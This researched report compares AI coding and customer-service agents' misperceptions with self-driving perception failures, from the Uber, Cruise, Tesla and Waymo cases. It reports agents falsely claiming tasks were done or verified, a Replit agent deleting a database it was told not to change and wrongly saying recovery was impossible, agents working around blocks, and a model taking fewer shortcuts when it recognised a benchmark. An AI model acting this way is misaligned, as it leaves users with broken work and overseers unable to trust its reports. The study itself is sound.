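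Extra reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, again without planted faults. The agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures on airline and retail tasks. Among the eight models, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length. In the reasoning Advani read, the Qwen model explained why the action should have worked and then concluded that it had, without checking the result.

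False claims made up only 3% of the failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, for instance by seeing whether a phone's connection had come back. Those checks may explain the low share, but telecom was the only domain that allowed them, and it may differ from the other two in other ways.

When agents do check their work, they often choose a check that is too easy to pass. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks spread over several devices, describes agents that confirmed that a file existed or a command had returned, but not that the contents were right. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The change the user was waiting for never appeared, and the tests could not have caught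 the mistake because they covered only the code. In a real session described in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an agent confirmed that 10 out of 10 tasks were complete just before the user ran into a missing database column.

An agent that overestimates its chance of success will also see less reason to check its work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to estimate their probability of success, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Reviewing the finished work didn't reliably improve the estimates. The agents tended to tell successes from failures slightly better before starting, when they had less information. Their estimates were most accurate when the researchers asked them to look for bugs rather than judge whether the work was correct.

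### How small risks add up

Trusting a confirmation can be a sensible bet for one action and a poor one for a long task. Suppose an action works 95% of the time. The message "OK" appears after 99% of successes, but also after 70% of failures, because the software often sends it before the work is finished. These numbers are invented. The belief update gives the chance that the action failed even though "OK" appeared:

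$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{OK}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.70}{0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.99} \approx 0.036$$

So the message lowers the chance of failure only from 5% to 3.6%. An agent that moves on at this point will be right 96 times out of 100, and its user might be quite happy with that. But suppose the task takes 20 such actions, and each one returns "OK". The chance that at least one of them has secretly failed is

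$$1 - (1 - 0.036)^{20} \approx 0.52$$

The agent has seen nothing but good news, and it is more likely than not that something is broken.

Now let the agent re-read the environment after each action, for example by reopening the record it has just changed. Say the re-read shows the change after 99% of successes and, because of the occasional stale page, after 2% of failures. If both the "OK" and the re-read are positive, the chance of failure becomes

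$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.70 \times 0.02}{0.05 \times 0.70 \times 0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 0.0008$$

or about 0.08%. Over 20 actions, the chance of at least one hidden failure falls from 52% to about 1.5%. The re-read is so much more useful than the "OK" because it rarely looks positive after a failure. Its 99% rate after successes is no better than the message's.

A re-read can also fail to show the change. In this example that happens after about 4.5% of the "OK" messages, so an agent on a 20-action task has a 60% chance of seeing it at least once. When it happens, there is about a 78% chance that the action failed and a 22% chance that it worked but the page was slow to show it. An agent that immediately repeats the action will sometimes place a second order or send a second payment, so it is better to look again first. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability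 Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) covers this delay, and also the risk that a half-completed action will pass a check that only tests whether a record exists.

The figures for 20 actions assume that each action fails independently, but real failures often share a cause. If the user's login has expired, for example, all 20 changes may fail together. In the extreme case where the actions always succeed or fail as a group, and the "OK" messages also share a single fault, the chance of any hidden failure stays at 3.6%, but a hidden failure means that all 20 changes failed.

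The calculation also assumes that the re-read and the "OK" go wrong independently. That holds if the "OK" comes from the page and the re-read fetches the record from the server. But if the agent just looks again at a page that updated itself when the user clicked Save, before the server had replied, it will see the new value whether or not the server stored it, and the risk stays at 3.6%.

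## What have these errors done in real use, and how common are they?

In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI emptied a folder of a user's files, reported that it had moved them, and then couldn't find them. The user, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta, published the session log and his explanation of the loss. The explanation spread more widely than the log, and parts of it are doubtful.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

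Gupta was trying out coding agents in a test folder he had made for the purpose. According to Slashdot, he isn't a developer and was experimenting with "vibe coding", which means describing software to an AI and letting it write the code. He asked Gemini to rename the folder it was working in and move the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project". Three accounts describe what followed: WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), a post by Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, who had read the transcript, and a Hacker News thread reproduced on frontpage. Together they give this sequence:

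1. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir` to create "anuraag_xyz project" one level up, on the desktop.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to move everything across. Some subfolders stayed behind, so it tried to move those individually.
4. It listed the old folder, saw no files and declared this stage of the work complete.
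5. Gupta looked on his desktop, found no new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent searched, found nothing and told him that it had lost his data.

Listing the old folder couldn't detect the problem, because the folder would be empty whether the files had moved safely or been destroyed. The result therefore shouldn't have made the agent any more confident that the files were safe. Listing the new folder would have been far more useful.

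The agent may not have been able to do that. It later wrote that its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If so, the harness let the agent send files somewhere it couldn't inspect. One Hacker News commenter wondered whether the same restriction had also blocked `mkdir`.

People agree much less about what happened to the files. According to Gupta, the new folder never existed, and Windows treats a move to a missing folder as a rename, so each file took the name "anuraag_xyz project" and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. But he also wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had prepared this analysis with the help of AI.

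Several commenters disputed this account. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single missing destination, while another wrote that Windows creates the folder. A third pointed out that overwriting should have left one file with the new name on the desktop, but the command output showed no such file. Overwriting is easier to explain if the agent moved the files one at a time, as Vanlightly describes, than if it used a single command. Running the same commands in the same version of Windows would resolve much of the disagreement.

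Even the failure of `mkdir` is partly an inference. The agent wrote that the command had "likely failed silently" only after the loss, when it was trying to explain a missing folder. If the harness returned nothing to indicate a failure, a careful person might have made the same mistake. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* instead describes the agent as misinterpreting a failed command, which puts more of the blame on the model.

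Whatever happened, the agent was wrong at some point. If the folder didn't exist, its report of success was false. If the folder existed and the files were in it, the agent was wrong to tell Gupta that his data was gone.

### False statements about the Replit database

A few days earlier, an agent made by the software company Replit had deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, although he had told it to change nothing. The deletion isn't evidence of misperception, because an agent can disobey an instruction while being right about every fact.

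According to Vanlightly, the agent afterwards told Lemkin that a rollback (restoring an earlier version of the database) was impossible and that the data was gone for good. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. The agent had been wrong about whether a usable copy existed, and a more trusting user might have given up.

WinBuzzer also reports that the agent created fake data and made false claims about its tests. The false claims count as fabrication. The fake data is less clear-cut, because developers often fill a database with invented records for testing. Such records mislead someone only if the agent presents them as real.

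Both agents said the data was permanently lost without establishing that it was unrecoverable. Vanlightly concludes that an agent in this position is a poor choice to repair the damage, because it plans the repair using the same mistaken view of the environment.

### A production release reported as healthy

Anthropic describes a better-documented case from 2026 in its June 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's testing) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. An employee had switched on a change to the company's live service and asked the agent to monitor it.

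About six minutes after the first data arrived, the agent reported that the release looked healthy, with "no error movement at all". An hour later, it still saw no reason to switch the change off. It had been searching the logs for one type of error and had correctly found none, but 77,000 errors had accumulated under other names.

Once it was clear that something was wrong, the agent estimated that the problem had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests, but the true figure was around a million. The agent's count relied on a log entry that requests produce when they end normally. Requests that hung until someone gave up, or until they reached a one-hour limit, never produced that entry, so the count did not include many of the worst failures.

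The agent also attributed an unrelated alert to the incident, repeating a helper agent's claim without checking the times. The alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change went live. The agent found the mistake after the employee questioned the claim.

The zero was accurate for one type of error, but the agent treated it as if it covered the whole service. The agents in Kaynar and colleagues' tests made a similar mistake when they added up half a table and reported the result as the total for the whole table.

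This case is better documented than Gupta's because Anthropic ran both the agent and the service, so it could compare the agent's reports with what had happened. Anthropic quotes the transcript by turn number, but it chose the excerpts, removed some details, and doesn't say how much the false reports prolonged the incident. The change caused the errors, and the agent's mistakes could only have delayed the response.

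Two other cases in the same document had less serious consequences. In one, the agent rebuilt a revenue-reporting workflow and told the user that it was "verified end-to-end". The agent had run only static checks, and the workflow failed as soon as the user started it. In the other, the agent was looking for bugs in a system for storing passwords and access keys. It wrote that two customers' keys could get mixed up, which would have been a serious security flaw. When the user asked for proof, the agent found that it had opened a session to test this claim but had done nothing in it.

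### Why incident reports don't give a rate

Users have reported more examples, though nobody has confirmed them. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of Google's programming tool Antigravity reports that clicking "Accept all" could leave proposed changes unsaved while the agent announced success and made up test results. If the report is accurate, the tool failed first and the model then invented the missing results. The agent's later explanation, that it had mistaken a "shadow filesystem" for the real one, is no more reliable than Gemini's account of its failed command.

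In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, the blogger therealjhuber describes asking Claude for a handover document with no hallucinations. Claude wrote that a command had printed a long run of consecutive numbers, but the command had returned an empty list. Claude caught this error itself when it reread the document.

Such reports show that an error can happen. To see why they can't show how often, let *N* be the number of times people use agents, *p* the chance of a harmful error in each use, and *q* the chance that someone notices the error and reports it publicly. The expected number of public reports is

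$$R = N \times p \times q$$

Only the number of publicly reported errors, *R*, is visible, and even that is hard to count. The same number of reports can also fit very different error rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people run 10 million sessions in a month and five errors become public. If one error in ten becomes public, there were 50 errors, or one in every 200,000 sessions. If only one in 10,000 does, there were 50,000 errors, or one in every 200 sessions.

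The value of *q* also differs between errors. A user is likely to notice an empty folder, and a dramatic apology from the agent is likely to attract news coverage. When an agent wrongly calls code "verified", the error may never attract attention, even if the code later breaks. Public reports are therefore a particularly poor guide to how common misperception is, because many of these errors look like success.

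Incident databases don't reliably show how common these errors are. The AI Incident Database's entry on Gupta's lost files links to a single press report, by WinBuzzer, which relies on Gupta's own analysis. The databases also differ in what they count as one incident. The AI Incident Database groups similar cases under the first one, so a common error can appear as a single incident. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), combines the lost files with a separate security flaw that could let attackers steal data.

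Comparing products by their incidents is equally unreliable. Gupta wrote that he was now ready to pay for Claude, which he said wouldn't accidentally delete his files. Several people on Hacker News replied that Claude had deleted theirs. One had asked it to remove a single function, and it removed the whole file.

### Anthropic's review of 886 sessions

A developer can do better than this because it has the records of ordinary sessions as well as the bad ones. For the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic sampled 886 sessions of everyday work with the model shortly before it was finished. Claude screened the transcripts with two prompts. One looked for issues that were unambiguously problems and seemed fixable. The other looked for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make and that would surprise colleagues. Anthropic then grouped the issues and gave the sizes of five groups:

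| Issue | Count | Share of 886 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented key details that it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

The guesses, the false reports of finished work and the invented details concern what the agent treated as true. Together they account for 60 sessions, or 6.8% of the sample, if no session appears in more than one group. Working around a block is a different fault, as with Replit's deletion.

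At a rate of 4.6%, a heavy user who runs 25 sessions a week would have about a 69% chance of at least one such guess each week, assuming that sessions are independent and resemble those in the sample. If the sample was random, the true rate of guesses is probably between 3.4% and 6.2%. The true rate of invented details, estimated from only three cases, could be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 1%.

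The bigger uncertainty is what the screening missed. In the release, revenue and password-storage cases, the user or a visible failure exposed the agent's mistake, and the transcript recorded it. If the user had accepted the false claim and closed the session, the transcript might have looked like a success. A reviewer who sees only the transcript will struggle to catch errors the user missed.

The same system card has some evidence that the count is too low. Anthropic separately describes four sessions to illustrate typical use, which it says it chose from near the median for the value of the work. In one, Claude presented a code change as verified by a test run, although it had edited the code after the run. In another, it made a confident but wrong claim about how a piece of software worked. Anthropic calls both sessions largely successful. Four examples can't establish a rate, but two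 errors in four typical sessions are hard to reconcile with a rate of 6.8% unless the screening counted only the more serious mistakes, as its prompts suggest it did.

Other features of the review could make the count too high. An agent that states an unverified guess can turn out to be right about the environment. Claude may also have flagged some harmless sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report checking Claude's labels against human ones. The company published the examples to support its conclusion that the model couldn't replace its researchers, not to estimate an error rate, so it had a reason to include failures that a product announcement might leave out.

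The sample also reflects use by Anthropic's staff, who know the model well and often challenged its claims. It can't show how often the same errors occur with less experienced users or another company's model. Laboratory rates are much higher (agents described 53% of incomplete file reviews as complete), but those tests used tasks in which the error was likely. Many everyday sessions give the agent little opportunity to make it.

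### Are the rates falling?

By June 2026, these errors had fallen sharply on Anthropic's own tests. In April, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview with two tests for invented inputs. One used prompts that called for a tool the model didn't have, and the other used prompts that referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations* by hugobowne, Mythos Preview invented something in 15.2% of cases on the missing-tool test, compared with 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 64.9% for Opus 4.5. The older models often wrote out a tool call and its result as if a database or command line had responded, while Mythos Preview more often told the user that it lacked the tool. On the missing-attachment test, Mythos Preview invented something in 6.2% of cases.

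Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced, so these figures don't decline steadily. They also come from prompts written to provoke the error.

The rate of misreported work dropped similarly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports, from the June system card, that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. (The rate for unverified guesses is also 4.6%, by coincidence.) Sonnet models are smaller, so model size may explain some of the difference.

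It is less clear whether the improvement has continued. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on coding tasks that offered tempting shortcuts. The model took them in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Its reports seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected the automatic grader was wrong to mark some runs as cheating. But the grader was right, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences changed what the code did. On this evidence, which peralice calls very tentative, Fable 5.2 made false or exaggerated claims about as often as Opus 5.5.

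Some models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. If recognising a test also makes a model's reports more honest, a laboratory score for honesty could make the model look better than it is in ordinary work, though peralice's experiment didn't measure the honesty of reports.

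Anthropic has looked for evaluation awareness inside the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) reports that the company linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse.

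No comparable series exists across companies. OpenAI's missing-image test also showed a large improvement from o3 to GPT-5, but it measured a different error, and both models date from 2025. None of these figures covers Google's models. A common test would help with comparisons, but it wouldn't show whether errors are becoming rarer in real use. For that, developers would need to repeat something like the 886-session review for each new model, using the same screening and having people check a sample of the agents' claims against the actual files and systems.

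## How do driving systems misperceive the road?

After a robotaxi crash, investigators can usually read a log of what the system detected, how it labelled each object and where it expected the object to go. The log can show where a misperception began, which users' accounts of lost files rarely do. In four American cases, Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier movements, Cruise's lost track of a pedestrian, Tesla's did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, and Waymo's drove into closed freeway lanes. These cases show ways that systems fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, which is also true of the incidents involving software agents.

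### Tempe: the discarded tracking history

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV being tested by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The SUV had Uber's own driving software and an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also explains how the software predicted where objects would go.

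The software predicted an object's path from the object's goal and tracking history. The goal depended on the object's type. For example, the software generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The tracking history was the object's earlier positions, which showed its speed and direction. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using those earlier positions and started a new history. An object newly labelled "other" had neither a history nor a goal, so the software treated it as standing still.

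| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
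| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly ahead |

Radar detected the woman when the SUV was about 350 feet away. She became visible in the camera recordings much later, about two seconds before impact. The software tracked her position until the crash but got her movement wrong. Someone walking at 3 mph covers about 13 feet in three seconds, nearly the width of a lane on that road, so a few seconds of positions should have been enough to show that she was crossing.

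Discarding the history explains only part of the error. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use some tracking history. Its prediction was still wrong because it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never gave her that label. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalkers, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

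At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around the object to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it placed her fully in the SUV's path, and the plan no longer worked. Avoiding her would now have taken harder braking than the software allowed, since it capped deceleration at about 0.7 g and also limited how quickly braking could build up.

The software then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second delay in braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The delay would end early if the operator took over, but the software did not alert her when it began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the vehicle brake violently for no reason. When the second ended, the crash was 0.2 seconds away. Maximum braking could no longer prevent it, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so the software sounded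 an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 73 feet from the point of impact, judging by its recorded speeds. Uber's limits let braking build up only slowly, so by a rough calculation, braking at once instead of after the delay would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. A slower impact could have made the injuries less severe, but the four seconds in which the software could have stopped the SUV comfortably had already passed.

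Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to account for pedestrians who might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before, and avoided hitting her. The company ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail, so the result shows that the changes address this crash but provides little evidence about others. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

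The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than the system's misperception, and listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors. It reasoned that developers should expect a system under test to have limitations like these and should protect people from them. Uber had instead removed one protection, since its software switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever the software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and slowed the SUV to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate somewhat how well the braking would have worked.

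### San Francisco: the misclassified impact

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact sent her into the next lane, in the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by lawyers and one by engineers.

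A Cruise car had been tracking a woman for more than half a minute before she crossed its lane on foot. About 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, its predicted paths for her and another vehicle were consistent with a collision between them, but its software didn't account for the possibility that two other road users might collide. The other vehicle struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, in view of the Cruise car's camera.

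The Cruise car stopped tracking the pedestrian 2.0 seconds before impact and from then on recognised her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when the car was 21.5 feet away. The engineers found that braking at that moment would have avoided the collision, but the car sped up slightly. It sent a braking command with 0.25 seconds left. Koopman points out that the software was responding to something it had detected occupying the road and assumed might be a person, rather than to a tracked pedestrian. The car hit her at 18.6 mph.

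After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it out of traffic, depending on details such as who else was involved, how severe the impact seemed, and whether it came from the front or the side. To locate the impact, the software used tracking data from the moments just before it. By then the woman was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from the lidar, and the software classified the collision as a side impact.

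So the car stopped for about a twentieth of a second and then set off towards the kerb, dragging the woman 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. An error in its map also contributed to the decision to move.

Several signs pointed to a person under the car. The left front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. It finally stopped because the software responded to the wheel slip, which it treated as a mechanical problem. Without that response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

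Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, defines the defect more narrowly, as the car's choice of response after a collision. Cruise wrote that the first impact had thrown the woman onto the ground and that its car "braked aggressively" before making contact. According to Koopman, she was at least partly on the hood before she went under the wheel, and the car braked harder than 0.5 g only after hitting her.

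These differences affect what needs fixing. Cruise updated its collision software, and with the update the car would have stayed still after hitting the pedestrian. As Cruise describes it, the update doesn't help the car track a pedestrian whom another vehicle has just struck, or brake when she first enters the lane.

Some people at Cruise thought this was too much to ask, and one called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". The engineers at least partly disagreed, since they found that some human drivers would have braked or swerved. They were firmer about the second half of the accident, concluding that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without finding out what. The decision to pull over is therefore much harder to excuse than the late braking.

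Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, if each of the 950 systems covered by the recall drove 100 miles a day, there would be one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

### Functional insufficiency

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, according to the NTSB, and Cruise's engineers identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as faults. A system with a functional insufficiency works as designed but creates a hazard because the design isn't good enough for the situation.

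The idea is central to ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that remain when everything is working, whereas the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, such as a sensor failure. ISO 21448 separates gaps in the specification, where the required behavior in a situation is undefined, from performance limits, where the specification is adequate but the sensors or algorithms can't meet it. The circumstances that expose either weakness are called triggering conditions.

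Both crashes involved a weakness in the specification and a limit on performance. In Tempe, the specification was weak because it discarded an object's history when the object was relabelled, and the system's rapid switching between labels was a limit on its performance. Both problems appeared when a woman walked a bicycle across the road in the dark. In San Francisco, the lidar's blind area close to the car limited performance, and the specification lacked a rule to keep the car still when a pedestrian had just disappeared beside it.

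Uber's software discarded the woman's history because its designers had decided that it should. A programmer might reasonably call some of this a bug, but the software did not depart from its specification, so it had no fault to report. A self-test can find a dead camera, and a spare camera can replace it, but a second computer running the same rule would have discarded the same history.

Every copy of the software also has the same weakness, whereas a recall for a faulty part often covers many vehicles of which only a few have the fault. Cruise reported the defect in all 950 of its systems. A "defect" on a recall form doesn't necessarily mean that anything had stopped working. To find such a weakness, developers have to think of the triggering condition or wait to encounter it on the road, and at Cruise's estimated rate a small test fleet could drive for years without encountering it.

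### Tesla: undetected poor visibility

A driving system also needs to know when its sensors have become unreliable, because "no vehicle detected" means less in thick fog than on a clear day. The belief update used for software agents shows how much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a car ahead. In clear conditions the cameras detect a car 99% of the time, and in strong glare 40% of the time, and they never report a car that isn't there. If they report nothing, the chance that a car is there after all is

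$$\text{clear: } \frac{0.30 \times 0.01}{0.30 \times 0.01 + 0.70} \approx 0.004 \qquad \text{glare: } \frac{0.30 \times 0.60}{0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.70} \approx 0.20$$

A system that doesn't detect the glare will treat the road as almost certainly empty, even though there is a one-in-five chance of a car.

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

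Federal regulators at NHTSA have been investigating whether that software works since October 2024. On March 18, 2026, they upgraded the investigation to a more detailed stage called an engineering analysis. The investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the agency had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In each of the crashes that Tesla's responses to the agency revealed, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

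This design relies on the driver as the safeguard, so a late warning is especially dangerous. A driver who can see the glare may not realise that it has affected the cameras. The agency believes the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they needed to take over.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though it wouldn't necessarily have prevented them. Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing the camera signal, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the glare problem. NHTSA wrote in March that it did not know when the detection update had gone out or which vehicles had it.

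Nine is not a reliable count. NHTSA believes that gaps in how Tesla recorded and labelled its data may have hidden further crashes.

NHTSA was still gathering evidence when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2. The letter calls the defect "alleged" and gives Tesla until August 12 to answer 24 requests. Among other things, the agency asked how long the system takes to detect an obstruction once it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime.

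In its letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla for its counts of correct, false and missed detections, the thresholds it used, and any trade-offs it saw when it tried to reduce unnecessary braking. A detector that reacts to every patch of haze will give drivers needless warnings, which they may learn to ignore, but a less sensitive one will miss real cases. Uber had faced a similar choice when it decided to delay braking for a second.

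### Waymo: closed lanes and hand signals

A car may enter a closed lane because of a failure of perception, interpretation or planning, and all three look the same from outside the car. It might not detect the cones. It might detect them but not identify the lane as closed. Or it might identify the lane as closed and enter anyway, because its planning software gives more weight to avoiding something else.

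In April 2026, Waymo recorded six events in Phoenix in which its robotaxis drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to giving the wrong priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

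That wording covers both planning and recognition but doesn't specify how many of the 13 events involved each. Waymo states that the cars in Phoenix didn't recognise the closure signs, but it repeats the "and/or" for the Bay Area. Even "recognise" is ambiguous, because a car can detect a sign without working out what it means for the road ahead. Waymo left blank the form's separate space for describing the cause. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* made the cause sound more settled by reporting only the failure to recognise closures.

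Waymo addressed both possibilities by improving how its software recognises construction zones and raising their priority over other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one, so the software no longer has to confirm the zone first. Another change made it easier for remote staff to help. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and every driverless car had the new software by June 29.

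Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then suspended freeway driving nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo says nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. In late November, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

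It isn't clear whether the June update failed or the cars met a different problem. The company says that, in unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, Reuters report in Claims Journal, 2026). This describes the behaviour but not its cause, so it doesn't support blaming perception rather than planning. The incident counts don't show whether the update helped, because they don't include the number of construction zones that the cars passed correctly.

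One incident looks more like a failure of interpretation. California's highway police sometimes slow a whole freeway by weaving a patrol car across the lanes with its lights on, so that crews can clear debris ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a video of a Waymo trying to drive past one of these rolling roadblocks, and Rivers adds that it briefly used the shoulder. The Waymo didn't hit the patrol car, so it had probably detected it, but it apparently didn't recognise that nobody was supposed to overtake. Hogan also found his first rolling roadblock confusing, but he slowed down and stayed behind. The Waymo's log could show whether the software misinterpreted the roadblock or recognised it and tried to pass anyway.

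Waymo's other November recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a robotaxi obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, about two weeks before filing the recall.

A human driver knows that an officer's order to stop still holds when a truck passes in front of the officer. The software may have lost track of both the officer and the order, much as Cruise's car lost track of a pedestrian who was still there. It could also have kept track of the officer but followed a rule that let the order lapse too soon. The published description fits both the first explanation, a tracking failure, and the second, a planning failure.

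Two earlier Waymo recalls show more clearly that a car can detect a hazard and still respond badly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) describes cars that could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. They had detected the bus, though they may have misjudged whether its signals were still on. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the school-bus update had worked because, according to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

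## How far do agent errors resemble driving perception errors?

Cruise's car lost track of a woman who was still beside it, and a Codex agent lost its record of files it had just edited. The two errors sound the same when described this briefly, but agent errors resemble driving errors less when their causes and the chance of recovery are compared, and how much less depends on the error.

| On the road | On the computer | How close is the match? |
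|---|---|---|
| **Missed object:** the detector reports nothing where a cyclist is riding | **Missed element:** the agent overlooks a tab in its screenshot | Close, since the answer was in the image both times, but the cyclist keeps moving and the tab usually stays put. |
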